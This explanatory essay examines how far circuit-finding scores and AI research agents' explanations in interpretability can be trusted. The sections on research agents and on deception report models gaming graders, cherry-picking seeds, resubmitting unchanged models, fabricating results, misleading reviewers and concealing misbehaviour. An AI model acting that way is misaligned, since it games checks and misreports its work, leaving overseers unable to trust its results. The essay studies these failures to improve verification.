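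*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches an even worse conclusion for errors that follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Score and quality are then negatively correlated among the top scorers. Some candidates just above the pass mark got there through quality, but the highest scores consist almost entirely of error.

The formula for a circuit score determines whether an error can lift one circuit far above the rest. Khadka's KL-based score f cannot exceed 1, which prevents this, and Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. The percentage of the logit difference recovered on each prompt has no such limit, so an assistant that ranks circuits by the average percentage might choose a winner because of one prompt.

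When a score has an upper limit, optimisation pushes many candidates close to it, whether they are right or wrong, and the score can no longer separate them. For instance, the searches with an overlap penalty found IOI subgraphs that shared few edges but averaged over 99% accuracy.

Kwa and colleagues also warn that quality and error are probably not independent in practice. In circuits, they could well be negatively correlated. For example, leaving out the heads that work against the right answer raises the IOI circuit's logit difference but makes the circuit a less complete account of the mechanism.

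### Choosing the test as well as the circuit

An assistant that writes its own experiments can choose the prompts, the ablation, the metric and the threshold. Suppose a wrong circuit has a 5% chance of passing in any one set-up, and the assistant tries 20 independent set-ups and reports one in which the circuit passed. The circuit fails in all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it has a 64% chance of passing at least once.

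Letting an assistant choose among set-ups can make most of the accepted circuits wrong. Suppose that an assistant submits 1,000 circuits, of which 200 are right, and that in any one set-up right circuits pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 5% of the time. With a single fixed set-up, 190 right circuits and 40 wrong ones pass, so 17% of the accepted circuits are wrong. If the assistant can choose among 20 set-ups, almost all 200 right circuits pass, but so do about 513 wrong ones, and 72% of the accepted circuits are wrong.

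Twenty set-ups is not many, since two options for each of Miller and colleagues' six choices would give 64, before the assistant changes the prompts, the metric or the threshold. Running twenty need not involve any bad intent, because researchers routinely try another ablation when the first gives an odd result.

Real set-ups are not independent, however, because they test the same circuit in the same model. If all 20 always gave the same result, the wrong circuit would still pass only 5% of the time. If the 20 scores are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one pass is about 34%.

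Correlation between set-ups makes a wrong circuit less likely to be accepted when the assistant needs only one pass, but more likely when a person requires several. If each set-up passes a wrong circuit 5% of the time, two independent set-ups would both pass it 0.25% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, both would pass it 5% of the time, so the second test adds nothing. The KL divergence, the logit difference and the probability difference, whose errors often coincide, fall between these extremes.

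The standard correction is to make each test stricter, which requires knowing how many set-ups were tried. To keep the chance that a wrong circuit passes at least one of 20 independent set-ups at 5%, each set-up may pass only 0.26% of wrong circuits.

### A policy trained on the score

The most direct test of the third premise so far is MechRL, from May 2026, because Khadka trained a policy to maximise faithfulness and sparsity. The policy starts with 3,000 candidate edges, which EAP-IG selects from the full graph of GPT-2 small. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. It cannot restore an edge. After each cut, the program runs the model and rewards the policy with the change in

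Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ × max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left, K is 3,000, f is the faithfulness score and τ is the target. The first term rewards small circuits, and the second penalises circuits that fall below the target.

Khadka set w to 1 and λ to 5. Cutting 30 edges therefore raises Φ by 0.01, while each 0.01 of faithfulness below the target lowers it by 0.05, as much as keeping 150 more edges would. The listed settings put the margin at zero, so the target was apparently equal to the faithfulness of all 3,000 candidate edges together.

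Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, consisting of four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. The versions differ in wording, such as "lasted from" or "took place between" for a span of years. He then froze the policy and applied it to seven other behaviours:

- choosing the right gendered pronoun
- making a verb agree with its subject
- completing an acronym
- two kinds of simple syllogism
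- naming a country's capital
- answering a multiple-choice question

For each behaviour, the policy made sixteen attempts and Khadka kept the most faithful circuit. With no further training, the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges. A short additional training run on each behaviour, which he calls a warm start, reduced them to between 290 and 700 edges and raised faithfulness in most cases.

The table compares the final circuits with the smallest circuits ACDC found that had a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Faithfulness is in brackets. Training included the first three behaviours, and the policy's circuits for the other seven come from the warm start.

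| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | Policy: edges |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 464 (0.98) |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 725 (0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 (0.94) | 390 (0.99) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 (0.91) | 440 (0.94) |
| Acronyms | 103 (0.94) | 445 (0.96) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 290 (0.92) |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 (0.92) | 700 (0.94) |
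| Country and capital | 113 (0.72) | 650 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 700 (0.93) |

ACDC never reached 0.9 on capitals. On the other nine behaviours, the policy's circuits are 1.4 to 5.8 times larger than ACDC's, though several are more faithful. Khadka reports this and claims only that a policy can learn to find circuits and reuse the skill. He says it does not beat a fresh search on circuit size or compute.

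The size gap matters for the third premise because it means the policy is a rather weak optimiser of its own reward. Based on the published figures, ACDC's circuit for the opposite syllogism would have a Φ of about 0.95, compared with about 0.77 for the policy's circuit. MechRL therefore provides little evidence about what happens to the score under heavy optimisation, since the policy didn't find available circuits that score higher by the same formula.

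The seven new behaviours do not test the premise either. They show that the policy's skill transfers, but its results are scored with the same f. Khadka notes that any sufficiently large subgraph of the candidate set reaches the target, so we learn little from reaching it. When he compared the warm-started policy with one trained from scratch, both met the target within a few tens of iterations, so he had to compare them by circuit size.

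The reported faithfulness is probably also a little too high, because it is the highest score from sixteen attempts and Khadka doesn't describe rescoring that attempt on a second set of prompts. This is the same selection effect as in the example with 100 candidates.

### What MechRL's validity checks can detect

Khadka recognised that a faithful circuit might be an artefact of the reward and ran three checks to rule this out. All three used the circuits from the frozen policy, before the warm start that produced the smaller circuits in the table.

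The first check counts how many of the components people had previously identified also appear in the policy's circuit. It is the only check that doesn't use f. Across the six new behaviours with named components, the circuits contain 42 of the 44, which looks impressive.

The circuits are so large that the result may mean very little. Each attention head has about 420 edges going in or out in the full graph. The policy's smallest circuit has 480 of the graph's 32,491 edges, and a random draw of 480 edges would include at least one from any given head 99.8% of the time. If one edge is enough for a circuit to "contain" a head, random circuits of this size would contain nearly every head that people have named.

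Real circuits concentrate on fewer components than random ones, so the true baseline is lower. The accurate IOI subgraph with 1,158 edges used about 70% of the nodes. If Khadka's circuits use the same share, choosing components at random would recover about 31 of the 44, and recovering 42 would be a real success. But each circuit would then contain about 110 nodes, so one that includes all seven components known for the gendered pronoun would also include roughly a hundred others. Khadka doesn't report how many components each circuit contains, so readers can't calculate the baseline or the precision, which is the share of a circuit's components that belong in it.

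The second check tested necessity, and the behaviours failed once Khadka removed the circuits. But removing hundreds of edges that EAP-IG ranked as important would probably break the model even if many of them were irrelevant. A fairer comparison would remove an equal number of other highly ranked edges.

The third check, specificity, compares each circuit with a random subgraph of the same size. This is a weak baseline because a few hundred random edges rarely form a working path from the names in the prompt to the output, so almost any competent search would find a circuit that scores higher.

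Khadka also compares the policy's circuit with a stronger baseline, which takes the same number of edges but chooses those with the highest EAP-IG scores. On nine of ten behaviours, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful as this baseline. Between 30% and 50% of its edges ranked too low to be in the baseline, and deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine behaviours. This is good evidence that the policy learned more than the ranking it started with, but it doesn't show that the circuits are right, because a policy trained to raise f should produce circuits with a higher f.

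A correct circuit with 300 irrelevant edges added would still pass all three checks, because it would contain the known components, removing it would break the behaviour, and it would beat a random subgraph. ACDC's circuits are much smaller than the policy's, which suggests that the policy's may contain irrelevant edges too. So MechRL has not shown that optimisation spoiled the score, but its checks could hardly have detected such a problem.

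### Research agents and their graders

Unlike a policy that can only cut edges or stop, a language-model agent can change its prompts or write a misleading report. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes adversarial effects as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak for such strategies, but warns that this could change. Several evaluations from 2026 show that models can now use these strategies.

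METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a gain as cheating if it comes from exploiting bugs in the test environment or from using strategies that the task forbids.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time, depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts left out, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. It also says that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR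 says this did not alter its conclusions.

OpenAI has acknowledged similar behaviour in its system card for GPT-5.6, which R&D World quotes as describing "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

Two studies from Anthropic come closer to delegated research. The first is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the work behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

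The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the random seeds that happened to score best, and inferred some of the hidden answers from the grader's responses. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

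Some of the tricks also worked on test data from a different source, a common check for overfitting. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. The agents' best method did carry over to two new datasets. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods, which had scored 0.78, on a production-scale model, it brought only a half-point gain, which was within the noise. They suspect their own implementation was partly responsible.

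The second study is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, and another model checked their code before each run. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

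Chen and colleagues then searched the records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). Only the resubmissions succeeded, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

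So optimising a score doesn't always destroy its meaning, particularly when the agents have to satisfy several different measures and cannot see the final test. This partly supports a weaker form of the third premise. But circuit scores are a less favourable case, because faithfulness measured by KL and by the logit difference are much more alike than tests of different behaviours. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more reward-seeking agents might tamper with the scoring or overfit even the hidden data.

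### Overfitting, selective reporting and deception

Similar inflated scores can result from quite different conduct. An assistant may search honestly and end up with a circuit that suits its particular test. It may run many tests and report only the favourable ones. Or it may knowingly mislead the person who will judge the circuit. The evidence for these three cases is uneven:

| Case | Other research tasks | Circuit work |
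|---|---|---|
| Honest search that overfits | Observed | Observed for search algorithms |
| Reporting only favourable results | Observed | Mostly inferred |
| Deliberate deception | Observed | Inferred |

Overfitting to the score can happen without a language model. Standard search algorithms produce pairs of circuits in which the worse one scores higher on faithfulness, about a fifth of the time under resampling. An agent that runs these algorithms and picks the highest score will have the same problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own work, because each winning method was the best of about 150.

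The lucky seeds and repeated submissions in Anthropic's two studies are clear examples of selective reporting. The closest known example in interpretability is an agent whose results came from an undisclosed subset, but that alone does not show why the agent chose the subset. Selective reporting is no harder with circuits than in other tasks, and it may be easier because there are 64 or more set-ups to choose from and each test takes only a few runs of a small model.

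Calling an agent's behaviour deception requires evidence that the agent knew what it was doing. Chen and colleagues had this evidence because they could read the agents' reasoning, where some agents planned how to disguise a forbidden step. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents where the model tried to get another instance to hide evidence. There seems to be no documented case of an assistant deliberately deceiving anyone about a circuit. It is reasonable to expect some cases, because the agents that now do circuit research are general-purpose models of the same kind, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

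A low rate of detected cheating would not prove that an assistant rarely cheats. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that more serious problems would also have been visible. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. The same caution applies to a final report on a circuit. The report may look identical in all three cases, so reviewers need a record of everything the assistant ran to tell them apart.

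## Checking what the assistant says each component does

The fourth premise, that verifying the subgraph also verifies the explanation that comes with it, is mistaken, as one head of the IOI circuit shows. Wang and colleagues classed head 7 in layer 10 as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of the right answer, "John". When Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the circuit, it answered from memory that this head lowers the score of the repeated name, "Mary", which would help the right answer.

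Both descriptions get the same three scores, because the scores depend only on which heads are in the circuit. One existing measurement favours the first description. The circuit's F rose when Wang and colleagues removed both Negative Name Movers, whereas it should have fallen if the second description were correct. But computing the scores doesn't involve comparing that result with either description.

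An explanation of what a component does needs its own evidence. Researchers have mostly graded agents' explanations against existing answers, either from published studies or from circuits that people had built.

### An agent that explains published circuits

Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that earlier studies had located and explained. The agent gets 20 prompts and works on one component at a time. In each round it analyses the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It has four tools:

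- a list of the prompt's words with their positions
- attention patterns, which show where a head looks
- activation patching with prompts that the agent writes itself
- the logit lens, which translates a component's output directly into probabilities for the next word

The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then used the finished descriptions to group components with the same function.

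The six test circuits were IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Pythia-160M, Greater-Than, Acronyms, a task about object colours, and Entity Tracking, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. The circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small had 18 heads instead of 26 because it omitted the Backup Name Movers, so the agent never had to explain heads that take on their role only when other heads fail.

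GPT-5 judged each explanation by choosing the published description that fitted it best. This is a lenient test, since a vague or partly wrong explanation passes as long as it is closer to the right description than to the others. Greater-Than has only two descriptions, one for all four MLP layers and one for all eight heads, so an explanation passes if it makes clear which kind of component it is about.

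For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of tool outputs for ten prompts and asked it for an explanation in one step. The agent did no better overall than this one-shot system, and neither consistently matched the published explanations.

Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing final answers hides the agent's main advantage. The agent tested its ideas by writing new prompts, which the one-shot system could not do. For example, it replaced the two people in an IOI sentence with a company and its client. But if those experiments had improved its explanations, one would expect some gain in accuracy, unless the published answers were flawed or Claude had already learned them in training. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* does report that an agent improved on one-shot explanations. That paper studied features in Gemma-2 models and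 weight-sparse transformers, where an agent is less likely to have learned the answers in training.

### Published answers can be wrong or familiar

An agent can lose marks for disagreeing with a published label that is doubtful. An earlier study labeled one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label is therefore a poor general description of the head, though it may still fit IOI sentences, where the head may behave more regularly.

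The problem is larger for the Entity Tracking circuit, where the original study labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the requested box and copy it. Only 12 of them attended most to the correct object in more than half of 500 examples. One head in layer 15 did so in 90% of examples, as its label suggests. Another in layer 24 did so in only 17%, and in 66% the logit lens showed a wrong object from the prompt as that head's top word. An agent that accurately described the layer 24 head would disagree with the reference answer.

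An assistant's explanation can also match a published one because the assistant remembers it. When asked directly about the IOI circuit, Claude listed the heads of five of the six classes by number and described their roles, although it also added two heads to the Duplicate Token class. Except in layer 10, all of the circuit's heads in any one layer belong to the same class, so an assistant that remembered only each layer's role could label 16 of the 18 heads.

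It would be hard to tell from the agent's work that Claude recognised the task. Claude never mentioned it, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still got some heads wrong. On Entity Tracking, it said it did not know the published circuit, but without running an experiment it guessed an account broadly like the published one.

To find out whether Claude was using its results or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the output of the tools on the IOI task. They randomly shuffled each result and mixed it with the original:

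(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed under moderate noise but fell substantially for both systems once α exceeded 0.7. The fall shows that the systems did not rely on memory alone.

The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret, because steady accuracy at moderate noise could come from either memory or good use of the evidence. Suppose the logit lens gives "John" a probability of 0.9 and shuffling moves this 0.9 to a random word. At α = 0.7, "John" still has 0.27 and the random word has 0.63. Over several prompts the random word keeps changing while the right name keeps appearing, so a careful reader with no memory of the circuit could still see the pattern.

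### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They exchange the query and key weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends, separately from the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it outputs. Both swaps are necessary because a Name Mover and a Negative Name Mover, for example, attend to similar places but have opposite outputs, so a KQ swap alone might make them seem alike.

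After each swap, the researchers compare the model's next-word probabilities with the original ones using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). This takes the midpoint of the two distributions and averages the KL divergence of each from it. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂))

They measure the distance between every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts and calculate a silhouette score for the agent's groups. For each head, a is the average distance to the rest of its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the silhouette is 0.5. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated groups, and negative values mean heads are closer to another group than to their own.

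The table gives the average silhouette for each way of grouping the heads. The last column is the rank correlation between the silhouette and agreement with the published groups, where 1 would mean that both measures give the same order.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
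| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The test separates sensible groups from random ones, but even the published groups score close to zero on Colored Objects. Greater-Than is missing, presumably because all of its heads belong to one group and there is nothing to compare them with.

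More fundamentally, the test never uses the descriptions. If an agent grouped the heads correctly but reversed the labels "copies the name" and "suppresses the name", the silhouette score would stay the same. The swap test checks which heads belong together but not what they do, and so covers only part of what an explanation adds to a subgraph.

The test's distances can also mislead. Two heads that hardly affect the output would look alike, whatever they compute, because swapping them changes little. Two heads with the same job could look different because a head moved to an earlier layer may lack inputs it needs. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. They suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs, but this would make the silhouette another score to select on. The agent's best run on Acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published groups' 0.16, and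 it is unclear whether that run was better or only lucky.

### How researchers plant a circuit

Planted circuits avoid both doubtful labels and memorised answers, provided nobody has published the components' roles. Tracr plants a circuit by compiling a short program into a transformer. One such program, for a task on which ACDC at first seemed to fail, computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x" at each position in a string. For "c, x, a", the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks so far.

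The resulting network is easy to check but unlike a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own space, whereas trained networks are thought to pack many features into the same space. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used the compiled networks as blueprints for training new ones. Their method puts three pressures on the new network:

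- It must give the right answers.
- Each part in the planned circuit must carry the value that the program assigns to it. In the example, the marks for "x, c, a" are 1, 0, 0. If one inserts those marks while the program is processing "c, x, a", its answers become 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The network must give the same answers when its own MLP output is replaced in this way.
- Parts outside the planned circuit must not matter, so replacing their values with those from another input must leave the answer unchanged.

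Without the third pressure, parts outside the plan still influenced the output. With it, the researchers trained the network until it passed all the replacement tests on separate validation data. They also found that its weights looked more like those of an ordinarily trained network, and that its accuracy after ablation followed such a network's more closely than Tracr's did.

These networks are still much simpler than language models. Each performs one small task, and the third pressure removes the kind of backup outside the circuit that complicated the IOI analysis. The training also determines what value a part passes on, but not how the part computes it. Gupta and colleagues say the benchmark is not suitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions, because it supplies circuits but does not describe what their parts do.

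### Explaining planted circuits

Khan and colleagues added the missing descriptions. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of the planted circuits, with 163 components in all. They traced each component back to the line of the program it implements, then gave it a short description and one of five tags:

| Tag | Job | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
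| Combiner | merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | detects a property of one input | 15 |
| Router | moves content from one position to another | 11 |

Their agent, HyVE, examines the components one at a time. It first *observes* a component by writing and running code that records its activity. It then *hypothesises* a role, without having seen the five tags. Finally, it *validates* the hypothesis by designing an intervention, running it and deciding whether the result supports the hypothesis. If the result refutes it, HyVE tries another, up to three in total. It chooses tags and infers what the whole circuit does only afterwards.

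This worked well with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the MLP layer that marks each "x". HyVE found that the layer's output for "x" differed greatly from its outputs for other characters, which were all similar. It proposed that the layer detects "x", and tested this by replacing the output for an "x" with the output for another character, and vice versa. Each replacement had almost the full effect expected from changing the character itself (0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is the full effect). This is good evidence for the description because we would expect a different result if the layer had a different role.

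The researchers tried four language models in HyVE:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag figures look less impressive when compared with simple guesses. Always answering "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. Knowing the type of component improves the guess, because every attention head in the benchmark is an aggregator or a router and every MLP layer has one of the other three tags. Calling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper gives 104 correct tags, or 64%. Claude got about 25 more tags right than that, and Qwen about five more.

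The descriptions are a harder test. Even the best model scored only 0.59, with half a point given for a partly correct description. One agent correctly described a head as computing the running fraction of "x", but added that it attends mostly to positions with an "x". In the reference description, the head attends equally to all earlier positions, so the answer counted as partly correct. But that attention pattern comes from the program, and training does not directly force the new network to copy it. The agent's claim might therefore be true of the trained head, and examining the head itself is the only way to check.

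Identifying the task is even weaker evidence. HyVE receives examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and is instructed to follow the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. A model that recognises a running fraction from a few examples can name the task without understanding any component. This would explain why Gemini named 83% of the tasks correctly while its descriptions scored only 0.59.

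Khan and colleagues saw the same thing when they gave Claude Code the job on 31 circuits, with the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

### Where validation fails

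The first hypotheses were generally sounder than the experiments planned to test them. On a sample of 17 components, a person rated whether each hypothesis followed from what HyVE had observed, on a scale from 0 to 2. The three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude) averaged 1.94 and Qwen averaged 1.41. When rated on the same scale for whether the planned experiment tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71.

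In one typical weak plan, HyVE proposed ablating the head that averages the marks and measuring how the output changed. A large change would show that the head matters, but not that it averages anything. This is the same confusion as in the fourth premise, where evidence that a part is necessary is treated as evidence for a description of it.

GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its attempts to run code ended in an error, often because it confused the dimensions of the data or misused a software library. When HyVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation. A final report should label these explanations as tentative, because readers could otherwise mistake them for explanations that passed a test.

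Without validation, HyVE passed its first hypothesis straight to the final report, and its description score fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the model. Validation as these agents perform it therefore does little to raise the share of correct explanations. Khan and colleagues still consider it necessary before anyone accepts an explanation, and they are right, because without a test, no one can tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

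Grading these tests is also hard to automate. Two people who rated the descriptions independently agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa was only 0.37 for whether an experiment tested its hypothesis.

### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a known circuit for adding three numbers. They chose ten components. Five attention heads carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, and one late MLP layer is needed for accuracy. Ablating the other four makes little difference, although some look important through the logit lens. The researchers included these four to see whether the agent would mistake a visible signal for a cause.

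They worked out the reference roles through their own interventions, and three people rated HyVE's descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of planted circuits, by a small margin, but it got seven of the ten components wrong here. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the logit lens showed the answer in that component's output. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal is a good reason not to use accuracy on planted circuits to estimate the error rate on real ones. Planted circuits average two components and by design contain few parts that look important but aren't.

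Claude's result is encouraging and unlikely to come from memory of the original study, which appeared after the models' reported training cutoff. But the ten components were given in advance. An assistant that also has to find the circuit could start from a wrong subgraph, and HyVE's results don't show whether it would detect the error.

### Recognising a concept and producing it

A description such as "the Portuguese feature" can contain two claims, one about when the feature is active and one about what it makes the model do. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests these claims separately. It uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. An AI agent receives a concept and must choose the feature that best fits it from the 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, probing them with short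 texts it writes itself. The benchmark has 20 concepts, including several languages, job advertisements and reports of clinical symptoms.

The activation score measures whether the feature is more active on texts that express the concept than on controls, such as an English text about Portuguese. It is 100 × max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the probability that a random target text activates the feature more than a random control does. If A is 0.95, the score is 90.

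The steering score measures whether the feature changes the model's behaviour. The researchers add the feature's direction to the model's internal state as it generates text, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the text expresses the concept. GPT-4o also rates text from the unmodified model and from the model with an equally large push in a random direction. The score is the increase over the higher of these two ratings, as a percentage of the maximum rating. A rise from 0.5 to 2.5 gives a score of 50.

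Across ten agents, the best activation score was 92.91, close to the 98.92 of reference features chosen by people. The best steering score was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the reference features. The agents were much better at finding features that respond to a concept than at finding features that produce it.

A feature can detect Portuguese without causing the model to write it, much as the Duplicate Token Heads in IOI detect a repeated name without writing the answer. A low steering score therefore doesn't disprove a claim about what a feature detects. But an assistant that has only measured when a feature is active has no grounds for saying what the feature does to the output. Tan and colleagues tested single features in two layers of one model, and the reference features are not always the best available. On Portuguese, the feature GPT-5.6 Sol chose steered slightly better than the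 reference.

Some of the agents' errors were simple misreadings. To find a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote probes with the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81) and had no steering effect. Yet when looking for a feature for cats, the same model noticed that a candidate also responded to "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", concluded that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it.

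GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with its feature for clinical symptoms. The feature had an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, which suggests that it responds to the format of clinical documents. The agent had designed this control but dismissed the response as negligible in its report.

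## Tests designed to break a circuit claim

The medical history that GLM-5.2 dismissed was a counterexample to the agent's own description of a feature. Counterexamples are easy to dismiss when the final result is an average, because one case barely changes it. Each test below takes something a claim implies and looks for an input or intervention where the implication fails.

### Swaps that should change nothing

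If an explanation is right, certain activations should be interchangeable. Suppose it says that a head records only which name is repeated. The head's output on one sentence should then work equally well in any other sentence that repeats the same name. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Write the explanation as a small graph of steps, and state which part of the model carries out each step.
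2. Pick an input and work backwards from the model's output.
3. Where the explanation says a part matters, use its activation from a random input on which the corresponding step has the same value.
4. Where the explanation says a part doesn't matter, use its activation from any random input.
5. Do the same for everything upstream, and measure how much worse the model performs.

Redwood Research's example is a model that takes three numbers as input and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. In the proposed explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. When the input is (5, 6, 7), A's activation can therefore be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's activation can't be replaced this way, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't.

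To see how the test treats other explanations, suppose the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the model works exactly as described. The last column rescales accuracy so that the intact model scores 100% and shuffling the right answers among the inputs scores 0%. Shuffled answers would still be right 73% of the time here, because most answers are "yes".

| Explanation | Accuracy after swaps | Performance recovered |
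|---|---|---|
| A checks whether the first number is over 3, B whether the second is | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but A's threshold is 5 | 89% | 60% |
| A checks the first number, B doesn't matter | 81% | 29% |
| A passes on the first number, B the second, and D uses both somehow | 100% | 100% |

The test catches both wrong explanations. But the vague explanation in the last row scores as well as the right one, because it allows swaps only between inputs with the same first two numbers. Rewarding an assistant for this score would therefore encourage it to make its explanations as vague as possible.

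In Redwood Research's own results, a more specific claim recovered less of a model's performance. The researchers studied a small transformer that judged whether a string of brackets was balanced. They claimed that two of its heads check the overall count and the first bracket, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding an account of how the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of the model's performance, and adding one for the third head instead recovered 84%. Adding both accounts recovered 72%.

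They also tested the standard account of induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. A simple version of this account recovered only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86%, partly by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by allowing information through more paths. Those changes may well be correct, but an assistant could also keep allowing more paths until the score is high enough, without finding out what information they carry.

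A wrong or incomplete explanation can pass in several other ways:

- It leaves out parts that work against the right answer. Scrambling the Negative Name Mover Heads in IOI can improve performance, which hides other losses.
- It names the wrong one of two features that always occur together. If the right answer is the first name in every test sentence, "copies the first name" and "copies the name that isn't repeated" allow the same swaps.
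- The data contain no suitable swap. If no other input shares the required value, the procedure can only draw the original input again, so it tests nothing.
- Scrambling removes noise. When two activations vary together in a way that hurts the model, drawing them from different inputs can make the model look better.
- It gets the direction of an effect wrong. A head that raises the score of "John" and one that lowers it both depend on the name "John", so the permitted swaps are the same.

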